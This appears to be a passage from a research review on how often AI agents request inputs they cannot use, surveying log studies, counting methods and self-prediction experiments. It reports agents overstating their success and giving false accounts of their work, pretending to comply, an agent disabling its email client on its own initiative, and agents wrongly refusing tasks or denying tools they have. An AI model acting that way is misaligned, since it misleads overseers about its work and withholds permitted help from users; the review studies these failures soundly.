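Researchers who build the deployment themselves don't have this difficulty. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents and trying to make them fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 as the model. They had persistent memory, email accounts, a chat server, files and a command shell.

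According to Shapira and colleagues, these agents lack a "self-model" good enough for them to recognize reliably when a task is too hard or when they should defer to their owner. They place the agents at level 2 on an autonomy scale from 0 to 5, where an agent can carry out well-defined sub-tasks by itself. At level 3, it would also notice when a situation was beyond it and hand control to a person. For example, one agent that had no tool for deleting emails disabled its entire email client to protect a secret, without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone.

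"Self-model" has a narrower meaning here than in the previous section, where it meant whatever determines a model's statements and assumptions about its abilities. In that broader sense, the agents had a self-model, but it was inaccurate.

The agents also asked for more than they needed. OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default, so an agent could write itself a to-do list and keep working through it. The agents rarely did this and instead asked their operators for detailed instructions and inputs. One agent, Ash, did so even after its operator told it to act autonomously. Shapira and colleagues partly attribute this to scheduling features that were faulty for part of the study, but even after the repairs they did not see agents work through their own to-do lists unprompted. Some of the requests were probably justified, because the agents often got stuck during setup and needed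 a person to install software.

These case studies show that such behaviour occurs with capable models and extensive tools, but not how common it is. The claim that the agents lack a self-model is an interpretation of that behaviour. An agent that had learned to check in often would ask just as many questions even with an accurate picture of its abilities.

### A count from chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) measures how often chatbots make false claims about their abilities in real conversations. The study analysed 391,562 messages in chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. A language model labelled the messages with 28 codes. One code is for the chatbot claiming or implying abilities or limits that it does not have, including promises it could not plausibly keep, such as keeping information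 private.

The model applied this code to 83,342 messages, on average 36.7% of the chatbot messages in each participant's logs. But this figure is unreliable. The researchers checked the code on 20 messages. The model had flagged 14 of them, and a majority of the human raters agreed with only 5 of those flags. If the same proportion held for all flagged messages, the average would be about 13%, but 14 messages are far too few for a precise correction. The raters also often disagreed with each other. Two of three rejected a message in which the chatbot claimed to feel the user's feet on the ground, and the researchers later decided that it probably should have counted.

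The labelling model saw only each message and the three before it, and the researchers had left hidden system and tool messages out of the logs, so it often had to guess what the chatbot could really do. The participants were far from typical users, and many of the flagged claims probably concerned bodies, feelings or cosmic powers rather than files. Still, one participant's complaint about the chatbot's access to information would fit many ordinary deployments: "sometimes you tell me you do, sometimes you tell me you don't."

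### Which failures reach a forum

Before users post on Reddit that an agent asked for something it couldn't use, they have to try to supply it, discover that the agent couldn't use it, blame the agent and think the episode worth describing. A user who ignores the request never finds out that it was pointless. A user who uploads an animated GIF to a model that sees only the first frame may not find out either, because the agent may give a confident answer based on that frame.

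The user with the Gmail connector could recognise the agent's false denial because they knew the connector was there. Someone less familiar with the product would probably have believed the agent and sent the email by hand. Public complaints are therefore likely to over-represent obvious failures and knowledgeable users.

A detailed report still helps researchers, who can use it to rebuild the deployment, repeat the task and see whether the agent makes the same request. To measure how often agents ask for inputs they cannot use in ordinary use, researchers need records of whole sessions, including the requests that went well, and of what each deployment could accept at the time.

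## Session logs: how often agents ask, and for what

Session logs record what users and agents wrote to each other, and usually the agent's tool calls. Unlike forum posts, they include the requests that went well. Several studies of large collections of coding-agent logs show roughly how often agents ask for things and what they ask for, but not how often the agents could have used the answers.

### What Claude Code stops for

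The most detailed breakdown comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers interactive sessions with Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. The study divides sessions into turns, each of which starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

To find out why Claude stops, the researchers sampled 500,000 completed turns. They had Claude analyse each pause, along with the surrounding session, and group similar reasons. They then merged some closely related groups by hand.

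| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials, tokens or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

The list doesn't include finishing the task, so the percentages evidently describe only pauses in which Claude asked for something, not all 500,000 turns. The five reasons add up to 92%, so the list isn't exhaustive.

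Users can make a choice, clarify a request or give approval by typing a short reply, which any deployment can accept. Requests for unusable inputs are therefore most likely among those for diagnostics, test results, credentials and access rights, which together account for 33% of the pauses. Most of these were probably also for inputs Claude could use, since a user can paste an error message into the chat as text. Some may have been unnecessary, because Claude Code has a command shell and can run many tests itself. A few may have been for inputs such as a recording of a failing page, which Claude could not watch.

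The study can't separate these cases, because Anthropic recorded why Claude stopped but not whether it could use what it asked for. The company warns that Claude "may ask unnecessary questions" and may not stop at the right moments. It adds that product features such as Plan Mode might affect how often Claude stops. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions, so they couldn't check what "diagnostic information" meant in any particular case.

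The study also covers 500,000 interruptions by users. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Claude had kept working in these cases, though it should probably have asked in at least some of them.

### How often it asks

According to Anthropic, Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Cosmic, a software vendor, reports in a blog post that Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted it in 7.1%. Together, these claims imply that it asked in fewer than 8.2% of turns on the simplest tasks.

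Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found a much lower rate than Anthropic did, a gap they call surprising. Their dataset, *SWE-chat*, is a public collection of almost 18,000 coding sessions with more than 229,000 user prompts, from open-source developers who installed a logging tool called Entire and agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code, used in about 69% of the sessions, asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns in those sessions, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote.

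Differences in the work probably explain some of the gap. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds in SWE-chat and 45 seconds in Anthropic's data, so the SWE-chat developers may have been giving agents smaller tasks. The type of task also matters. Across SWE-chat, agents stopped to ask in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written or changed, but in 2.7% when the user wanted code explained or tested. Both rates are far below 16.4%.

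A change over time is a less likely explanation, because the rate in SWE-chat stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026, and the start of that period overlaps with the end of Anthropic's.

SWE-chat also lacks some failed sessions. Entire publishes a log only when the developer commits code, so a developer who abandons all of the agent's work leaves no record. If agents ask more questions in sessions that go badly, the published logs will understate how often they ask.

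How the researchers counted questions probably matters more than any of this. Baumann and colleagues appear to have counted only uses of AskUserQuestion, Claude Code's tool for multiple-choice questions. If so, they missed every question that Claude wrote as ordinary text at the end of a message. Anthropic had Claude read the sessions, which would catch both kinds.

The interruption rates support this explanation. Users interrupted in 4.5% of turns in SWE-chat and 7.1% for the most complex tasks in Anthropic's data, which is about 1.6 times as high. The rate of questions from the agent differs by a factor of more than 5. Simpler tasks or different users could explain why both rates are moderately lower in SWE-chat, but they don't easily explain why the gap is so much larger for questions.

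The SWE-chat count may leave out many requests for the inputs most likely to be unusable, because an agent that needs a log or a recording would more naturally ask for it in a sentence than through multiple choice. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), a small study of sessions spent speeding up low-level code, counted 35 structured questions from Claude Code to its user, and 24 of them offered an option to accept the current state or stop.

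### A rough rate for requests that could go wrong

Combining the two studies gives a first estimate of how often Claude Code asks for test results, diagnostics or access. If it asks something in 3% of turns, and 33% of its questions are of these kinds, the rate is

0.03 × 0.33 ≈ 0.01

or about 1% of turns. SWE-chat sessions average about 13 prompts, so this would be one such request in every eight sessions or so.

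The 3% and 33% figures shouldn't really be combined, because they come from different users and different definitions of a question. If the 3% covers only multiple-choice questions, it misses plain-text requests, and the share of the counted questions that ask for test results or access is probably well below 33%. The estimate could be several times too low for difficult work, since replacing the 3% with the 16.4% figure for the most complex tasks would give 5.4% of turns.

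Neither study reports what share of these requests were for inputs the agent could not have used. For illustration, if the share were 10%, users would get a request for unusable input about once in 1,000 turns, or once in 80 sessions. If it were 1%, they would get one about once in 800 sessions.

### Complaints in the logs

Developers sometimes object when an agent does something wrong, and these objections are easier to find than the errors themselves. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used such objections to study 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. Of these sessions, 5,785 came from an earlier release of SWE-chat, so the two studies are not independent. The rest came from SpecStory, a tool that saves chats with coding agents as text files.

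The researchers used GPT-5.4 to read each session and record every episode in which the agent departed from what the developer said or meant and the developer visibly corrected it or pushed back. A second pass with the same model removed poorly supported records, reducing the total from 29,896 episodes to 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

Tang, Chen and colleagues sorted the episodes into seven main categories, which can overlap. "Inaccurate self-reporting" applies to 22.58% of episodes and covers false accounts of the agent's own work. Typically, the agent says that a feature works and the developer finds that it doesn't. The definition explicitly excludes predictions that turn out to be wrong, such as "send me the video and I'll look at it" from an agent that can't view video. The 22.58% is therefore almost no evidence of how often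 agents ask for inputs they can't use.

In a closer example from the study, an agent declined to take a screenshot even though it had Playwright, a browser tool that can take them. Tang, Chen and colleagues describe this as an agent misjudging which tools it can use. They classed it as a violation of the developer's explicit instructions, the largest category at 38.33%, and attributed it to a default habit that overrode the instruction. Such defaults caused about 5% of the violations, but that group also includes agents that wrote more elaborate code than the developer wanted.

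The screenshot case is a false denial, like the case of the agent that said it couldn't send email. If the agent had then asked the developer to take the screenshot, the request would have been needless rather than unusable. The same category includes agents that kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to. None of the dataset's categories is about requests, so anyone looking for bad ones would have to search several categories.

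### Requests that nobody complains about

A method that relies on objections will miss most requests for unusable inputs if users rarely object to them. Suppose again that an agent asks for a recording of the flickering menu. A developer who knows the agent can't watch video may type a description instead. The log then shows a request followed by a helpful answer, so nothing appears to have gone wrong. A less experienced developer may upload the recording first and then type the same description without complaining. Someone else may close the session and fix the menu by hand.

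None of these developers pushed back, so Tang, Chen and colleagues would have no episode to record. They also told GPT-5.4 to ignore failures in work that the agent had started on its own initiative, which could rule out a request that the developer never invited. In the second pass, about 39% of the rejected records were dropped because they showed no correction or dissatisfaction from the developer. This was sensible for the study, since the model had sometimes criticised agents for things the developer didn't mind, but it would also remove a real request for unusable input if the developer had patiently worked around it.

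Tang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their data leave out failures that users silently work around, and that this undercounts some kinds of failure more than others. Developers tend to protest when an agent breaks an explicit instruction, but they may quietly fix a small coding error themselves. Requests for unusable inputs are probably more like the small errors, because the user can usually give the agent something else easily.

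Evidence from ordinary chatbot conversations suggests that users often don't say when something has gone wrong. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) analysed 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, the chatbot logs that include an assistant asking for attachments it couldn't receive. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to label the conversations, and it marked 62,557 as containing some kind of failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign of a problem, and in another 9%, the user reacted to some problems but missed others.

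Many WildChat users sent only one message, so they had little chance to object. Among conversations with several messages, the share of invisible failures was 50%. Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single-message prompts to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but most of the remaining failures would still have been invisible.

These percentages depend on what an AI model labeled a failure. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of the labels when both worked from the same short summary of each conversation, and on 86% when they had only the full transcripts. The higher agreement doesn't show that the summaries were right. The 79% also covers failures of every kind, and users might be more likely to complain about a wasted recording than about a vague answer. Still, even if users object to half of unusable requests, a count of objections will miss the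 other half.

### How to count unusable requests directly

A direct count would start from the agent's requests rather than the user's reactions. The method below is modelled on the promise checker in *Empty Commitments*, a study of promises that agents cannot keep.

The researchers first extract every request for an artifact, including those in plain text. For each request, they record what the agent asked for and why, how the user was supposed to deliver the artifact, and whether it was for the agent or someone else. The people or models doing this should not know what the deployment can do. Otherwise, they may overlook a request for a log file because it seems unremarkable, and pick out a request for a video because they know it will fail.

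Other researchers, working separately, list what the deployment let the agent do on the date of the session. They would draw on the tool descriptions, the system's instructions to the agent, the permission settings and the product documentation. The date is essential because GitHub changed what Copilot could pass to a Claude model within a single month. The list also has to include indirect ways to use an input, such as a shell with a program that turns video into images.

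A fixed rule then uses the two records to classify a request as unusable if no route on the list would let the agent use the artifact for its purpose. If the list is incomplete, the rule should return "unknown", and the researchers should report how often this happens. They can use the same records to mark needless requests.

People need to check a sample of the results, particularly if a language model does the labelling. In a study by Baumann and colleagues, two people judging whether and how users were pushing back agreed 89% of the time. The model that then labelled the whole dataset matched the agreed human answers in 67% of cases, or 79% when it only had to detect whether there was any pushback.

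Labelling errors distort the measured rate more when unusable requests are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are unusable. A labeller that catches 90% of the unusable ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag about 9 real cases and 50 false ones, so the measured rate would be 5.9% instead of 1%. People should therefore review every flagged request. To estimate how many cases the method missed, they should also read random samples of the unflagged requests and of turns in which the extraction found no request.

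Finally, the researchers check what the agent did with each artifact it received. It may have used the artifact, admitted that it couldn't, or described contents it never saw. These outcomes test the rule, because if an agent successfully uses a file classed as unusable, the list of affordances was wrong. The researchers still need the rule because many users never send what the agent asked for, and a confident reply doesn't prove that the agent used the file, as with the animated GIF.

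### How many requests a count would need

A count might find no unusable requests at all, and the result would still be informative if the sample were large enough. If the true rate is *p* and the requests are independent, the chance of finding no cases among *n* requests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

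Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. If researchers check 600 requests and find no unusable ones, the rate is probably below 3/600, or 0.5%. The table's last column uses the rough estimate that 1% of turns contain a request for diagnostics, test results or access.

| Requests checked, none unusable | Upper limit on the rate | Turns to search |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 30,000 |
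| 600 | 0.5% | 60,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 300,000 |

At that rate, the 229,000 prompts in SWE-chat would contain about 2,300 such requests, enough to lower the limit to about 0.13%. If the researchers did find cases, 600 requests would give only a rough estimate. For example, six unusable requests would put the rate at 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4% to 2.2%.

These limits hold only if the method catches every case. If it catches only two thirds of them, the limit after finding none in 600 requests is 0.75% instead of 0.5%.

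The assumption that requests are independent is harder to satisfy. One developer's requests usually come from the same deployment, so if the agent can't read a certain file type once, it probably never can. In the extreme case, 600 requests from 60 developers would provide no more information than 60 independent requests, and the limit would rise to 5%. About 16% of SWE-chat sessions come from one repository, which belongs to Entire. A good sample would include a few requests from each of many developers. The researchers would also report results separately for each kind of artifact, because an overall average can hide failures with one kind.

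### Which public logs could support it

*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public collection of coding agent logs that includes the prompts and the agents' output, with 635,886 sessions from 40,565 public GitHub repositories. The logs contain the agent's reasoning text, its tool calls and their results. They also include failed sessions, which SWE-chat often lacks. Nearly all the sessions come from one product, the Copilot cloud agent, so researchers could reuse much of one list of affordances across them, updating it as the product changed.

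But unlike Claude Code on a developer's computer, this agent runs on GitHub's servers without the developer present, and normally presents its work as a pull request, a proposed change for others to review. If the developer replies, GitHub starts a new session in a fresh environment. The agent therefore has fewer chances to ask for something partway through, and researchers would have to look for the answer in a later session of the same task. Richards and colleagues warn that the session records often lack the surrounding comments and the repository's custom instructions, and that extracting these from the logs may be hard. Researchers could use AgentLogs to count how often agents that work in the background ask for something, but the result might not apply to agents that work alongside a user.

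SWE-chat fits the usual situation better, since the developers in it were at the keyboard and the logs contain full conversations with tool calls. However, it is harder to tell from these logs whether an agent could use what it asked for. Baumann and colleagues did not collect images that users attached to their prompts, and they removed passwords and access keys before publishing the data. Researchers could often see that an agent had asked for a screenshot or a key, but would have to infer from its next actions whether it received the input and could use it. Developers can also install extra tools, and the logs show which of these an agent used but may not show every tool it had.

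The SpecStory logs are less suitable. In the collection that Tang, Chen and colleagues studied, 44% of all sessions don't record which agent the developer was using, and most of these came from early SpecStory exports. Without knowing the agent, nobody can reliably list which inputs it accepted. The logs can also omit tool calls and file edits, so an agent may have obtained a file without the log showing it.

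Two other collections are no help to outside researchers. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, analysed 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions from June 2026 as a computing workload, but according to Richards and colleagues it published only aggregate figures. The smaller TraceLab covers 43 developers, but its creators removed the prompts and the agents' output before releasing it.

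WildChat may be the easiest dataset to start with. Its software passed only text to the model, so the affordance list is very short and the model could not have used any file it asked users to upload. Potts and Sudhof have already had models tag clarifying questions in their 100,000 conversations and have published their code and data. A researcher could begin with the tagged messages, then search the rest for words like "upload" and "attach". The result would be an actual rate for one type of unusable request, though only for free chatbots from 2023 and 2024.

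Researchers have already counted other agent behaviour in similar ways. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the AI evaluation group Transluce built automated judges for specific kinds of misconduct and ran them on SWE-chat. It found that agents seriously overstated their success in 1.8% of 4,788 transcripts. The figure was 0.1% in Transluce's own coding sessions, so a rate from one group of users may not hold for another.

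No published study appears to have counted how often agents request inputs they cannot use. Most log studies focus on what users write. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), for example, classifies 380 prompts that developers wrote to coding agents, and uses the agents' replies only to understand the prompts. The companies that make the agents could do the count most easily, because they have both the sessions and the exact configuration of each product. Anthropic already uses Claude to identify the reason for each pause. It could also give Claude the session's list of tools and accepted inputs, and have it judge whether the agent could have used what it requested.

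## Experiments on whether models can predict what they can do

If overconfidence is why agents ask for inputs they can't use, they should also be overconfident when researchers ask how likely they are to succeed at a task. Several research groups have asked this, mostly about programming tasks, where automatic tests show whether the model succeeded. Nearly all the models were overconfident, but the experiments didn't measure whether a model knows if it can open a video.

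### Predicting success at programming

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. The newest were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first experiment, each model estimated its chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python problems, and separately tried to solve them. Every model overestimated its success rate.

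Most models still did better than chance at distinguishing the problems they would solve from those they would fail. The researchers measured this discrimination with the AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen problem it solves than to a randomly chosen problem it fails. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to discriminate better, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

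In the second experiment, a model was offered nine work contracts in a row, each for one Python problem, and could accept or decline each one. It earned a dollar for a correct solution and lost a dollar for a wrong one. The researchers chose problems so that accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The models' choices were roughly rational given their stated probabilities of success, but those probabilities were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. After seeing some of their own failures, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. Their ability to pick the right ones barely improved.

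This result gives some support to inferring an agent's confidence from its requests, because the models acted on the probabilities they stated. However, the contracts explicitly penalized failure, whereas an agent that asks for a screen recording faces no penalty if the recording is useless.

In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 real software bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark and re-estimated their chances of success after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

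*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. One agent attempted each task, and another agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the attempt.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate three quarters of the way through | Estimate for the finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
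| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 17% | 61% |

Gemini had the largest gap for finished work, estimating a 77% chance of success on average but succeeding 22% of the time. Its estimates before starting were even less accurate, averaging 99%. Claude Opus 4.5 was underconfident three quarters of the way through, but its confidence was about equally low on the tasks it went on to solve and the ones it failed, so it was little help in predicting which tasks it would fail.

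The researchers also told the reviewing agents to look for bugs before giving an estimate. This reduced overconfidence in all three models. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates by an average of 0.11 for working solutions and 0.12 for broken ones, so the model became more cautious without getting any better at telling them apart.

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, measured success rates more precisely by having three open models attempt each command-line task 32 times. The models predicted their success from the task description alone. On two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 and 15 percentage points, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident by 38 and 41. On one task, both models predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

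The identical predictions suggest that both models based their estimates mostly on how hard the task looked, not on their own abilities. Their predictions were much more accurate on another task, where one model predicted 96% and solved it 29 times, and the other predicted 18% and solved it once.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separates these two kinds of judgement. Two small, untrained agents carried out tasks in a text-based household simulation. Their confidence in the first three steps predicted success well across different tasks, with an AUROC of about 0.83, but between attempts at the same task the scores were only 0.61 and 0.46. Early on, attempts at one task look much alike, so nobody could have predicted their outcomes very well. But the results do show that a model can get a high score mostly by recognising hard tasks. That skill wouldn't help an agent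 with the flickering menu, since the bug is the same whether or not the deployment accepts video.

### What models say and what they do

A model may attempt a task even when it can correctly predict that it will fail. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with a method called KAPRO. The researchers gave 18 models 1,076 tasks. In one condition, the model could not carry out the task and had to list the tools it would need. In the other, it worked freely and the researchers recorded which tools it called.

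On tasks that required outside tools, such as those involving live data, nearly all models listed the right ones. They did much worse on 398 tasks that needed no tools, such as translating or summarising text. The scores below are roughly the percentage of these 398 tasks for which the model listed or called no tools.

| Model | Listed no tools | Called no tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94 | 59 |
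| GPT-5.5 | 68 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 45 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 46 |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 8 | 45 |

GPT-5 usually answered correctly that it needed no tools but often called one anyway. It may have been checking its work, which has little downside. GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B listed tools they then didn't use. Asking for a list may have implied that some tool was necessary. In either case, a model's answer about which tools it needs poorly predicts which ones it will use.

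*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested 16 models from eight labs; the models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. In one experiment, the models predicted their performance on 112 tasks that each combined two areas of skill. Every model's average confidence was above 0.73, but none got more than 54% of the tasks right. The models' prediction errors were also larger for combined tasks than for single areas, with average differences ranging from 0.43 to 0.76. A model that can judge its separate skills fairly well may therefore still misjudge a task that needs both.

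Wang then tested whether models act on what they know about their weaknesses. In areas where a model was weak, it went ahead and gave a wrong answer 60% of the time. Showing the models their own scores made no significant difference. When an outside program used the scores to control which parts a model could handle alone, the figure dropped to 14%. The drop is less impressive than it sounds because the measure doesn't count declined or delegated work as failure, so a program that stops a model from answering will lower the figure even if the model would have been right.

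*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) uses a test called the Delegate Game, which doesn't ask models how confident they are. After seeing examples of how well a teammate did, the model either answered each difficult question or passed it to the teammate, aiming to get as many right as possible between them. A model that can sense its own uncertainty should pass the teammate the questions it would get wrong.

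Ackerman compared these choices with the models' answers on an earlier test, after removing the effect of visible clues such as a question's subject and length. Many models were more likely to delegate questions they had got wrong, but the partial correlation was never above 0.3 (1 would be perfect). Newer models, the most recent being GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, generally did better. Some models tended not to delegate even to a teammate who had answered everything correctly. Ackerman suggests this tendency may come from training.

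*Nudgeability* (2026) gives another reason to be careful about inferring confidence from behaviour. It inserted sentences into models' reasoning just before the models decided whether to delegate a question to a tool. Sentences that expressed neither confidence nor doubt usually had little effect, but in one experiment such a sentence made Qwen3-32B delegate 31.4 percentage points less often. Requests for files might be just as sensitive to wording, so researchers should test several versions of the same situation.

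### Knowing whether a video will open

An agent can know everything about its tools and still be unsure whether it can fix a difficult bug. But its deployment usually either accepts video or doesn't, and the agent could learn which from its tool descriptions or by trying to open a file. The programming experiments don't test whether a model knows which inputs it can use, because they measure success in a setup that stays the same from task to task. A model that overestimates its success at repairing software by 40 points may still know exactly which files it can read, and accurate predictions about programming don't show that a model has this knowledge.

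The closest test is a set of 1,456 "Minimal Self" questions in Li, Xu and colleagues' *AwarenessBench* (2026) about what an AI system can be or do. One asks whether the model needs three meals a day to live. Another asks whether it could more plausibly persuade someone with thoughtful messages or with its charm and beauty. *AwarenessBench* covers 18 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Guessing would score 50%, and the reported improvement over guessing implies an average of about 81%.

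However, the right answers to such questions are mostly the same for every AI system, while the answer to "can you watch video?" depends on the product. The researchers also list a lack of direct perception as one of a model's basic limits. A model that applied this rule too broadly might deny that it can read an image the user has just uploaded.

*Line of Duty* (Kale and Nadadur, 2025) tested whether models judge their own limits consistently. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote tasks that they classed as feasible or infeasible for themselves. Each model later received 800 of its own tasks and could either attempt them or call them infeasible. A model's two judgements agreed at most 80% of the time.

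Tasks that lack necessary context are the closest category to a missing input. Four of the five models leaned towards answering tasks that they had earlier called infeasible for this reason, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned strongly the other way. Kale and Nadadur call the first pattern "conservatism", because the model was stricter when it wrote the tasks. But they also suggest that the models may have filled in the missing context from their training data, in which case answering was the mistake. The study measures whether a model's two judgements match, so it can't show which one was correct.

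None of these studies tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Fable models. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5.1, but it studied how well they judge time. The agents mostly overestimated how long tasks would take them. The researchers also asked them how long a finished task had taken. When the researchers removed clues about time from the record of the work, the typical error more than doubled for the two GPT models and nearly doubled for Fable. The agents evidently relied on information in front of them to judge their own running time. If the same is true of file types, the information a deployment gives an agent may matter more than how capable the model is.

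### Five possible causes

An agent that asks for a recording it can't watch might be imitating human writers who could have watched one, or relying on information that was true of an earlier product. It might have no information about its deployment, or have the information and fail to apply it. It might also be using the request as a polite way to end its turn. Researchers can compare these explanations by asking the model whether it can watch video, telling it the answer, and changing which inputs the deployment accepts.

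| Cause | If asked "can you watch video?" | If told that it can't | If the deployment gains or loses video support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of people | Usually answers correctly | Asks for fewer recordings, but the habit partly remains | Asks for recordings about as often as before |
| Outdated beliefs | Confidently says yes | Corrects its answer and stops asking | Keeps acting as suited the earlier product |
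| No information | Guesses, with answers that vary | Corrects its answer and stops asking | Doesn't change unless it can see the difference |
| Information not applied | Answers correctly | Improves little, unless the reminder comes just before the request | Changes its answer but not its requests |
| Polite ending | Answers correctly | Asks for something else instead | Ends with a request about as often as before |

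If the imitation hypothesis is right, a model will ask for inputs it can't use mostly when they are things people commonly ask for. Researchers could test this by comparing how often it asks for recordings with how often it asks for something equally unusable but rarely mentioned, such as an obscure file format. If the model instead fails to apply information it has about its abilities, it should ask for both when the task calls for them.

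Outdated beliefs more easily explain why a model denies abilities it has than why it requests inputs it can't use. Products have mostly gained abilities over time, so a model trained on information about an older product will tend to underestimate what it can do. To ask for a video it can't watch, it would have to be relying on information about a more capable product. It might have learned that ChatGPT accepts some video files but be running in a coding tool that doesn't. Comparing models trained before and after a product change would help test this explanation.

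A related possibility is that models describe AI assistants in general when asked about themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. When the models were given a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of only 0.04 with their actual behaviour. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well, at 0.28. Other models' predictions about themselves matched a model's behaviour better still, at 0.35.

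Blandfort and Pawar studied behavioural tendencies, and a model could know which file types it can use better than it knows its tendencies. But if the same pattern holds for inputs, models will answer questions about video based on what is typical of AI assistants. They would then be wrong in any product that accepts more or fewer kinds of input than most.

A lack of information doesn't fully explain an unusable request either. An agent that asks for a video without knowing whether it can use one must also be too optimistic or give too little weight to the user's effort.

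The WildChat assistant admitted that it couldn't receive attachments, which suggests that its request didn't come from a confident but outdated belief that it could. The request could still have been imitation, a polite way to end the reply, or a failure to apply information the assistant had. The user's follow-up may have prompted the admission, so researchers should take a separate copy of the conversation, stopped just before the request, and ask the assistant there whether it can receive attachments.

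Even then, a single answer isn't reliable. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly identified lignite as a brown, fibrous type of coal, but said it didn't know when researchers asked whether it knew the answer. O'Brien and colleagues found five kinds of response when WildChat users asked for something the assistant couldn't do: it refused, answered with qualifications, steered the user to a different task, pretended to comply, or tried without mentioning any limits. Researchers would need to ask many times, in different ways, and also give the model a file to see what it does.

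To test whether a request is just a polite way to end a message, researchers could send the agent something it asked for and can use. The agent should use it if the request was genuine, but may ignore it if it was only closing the conversation. Researchers could also tell the agent that it may say it has run out of ideas. If it then makes far fewer requests, many of the earlier ones were probably there to fill the end of a message.

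The most informative single measurement may be how much the agent's requests depend on its deployment. If it asks for a recording in 40% of runs when it can watch video and in 38% when it can't, its requests have almost nothing to do with its abilities, whatever it says about them when asked. A well-informed agent might ask in 40% of runs when it can watch video and in none when it can't. About 80 runs in each deployment would be enough to detect a drop from 40% to 20% with 80% power at the 5% significance level.

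Several causes may act at once. For example, an agent could learn from human conversations to ask for a recording, and then fail to check its list of tools before asking. Telling it to check might prevent the request without removing the habit.

### Errors in both directions

One agent in the user reports denied that it could send email despite its Gmail connector, and one in the session logs declined to take a screenshot even though it had a tool for it. These cases suggest that agents don't simply overrate themselves, because if they did, they would rarely deny abilities they have.

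Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, produced mistakes of this kind in an experiment. They asked six models 500 simple questions, then repeated them with a related but unnecessary tool available. The share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite dropped from 99.4% to 23.4%, though it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. For example, it could identify an anemometer, the instrument that measures wind speed, but when it had a weather lookup tool, it said that it could only provide weather information.

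Paturi and colleagues suggest that some models treat a tool's purpose as a limit on what they may do. The models still had the knowledge they needed, and the deployment hadn't forbidden them to answer. Accuracy fell most where the tool's purpose was closest to the question, as when a model with a tool for definite integrals had to find an indefinite one. This implies that models can misread information about their deployment as well as ignore it. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-OSS 20B were almost unaffected, however, and all six models are older.

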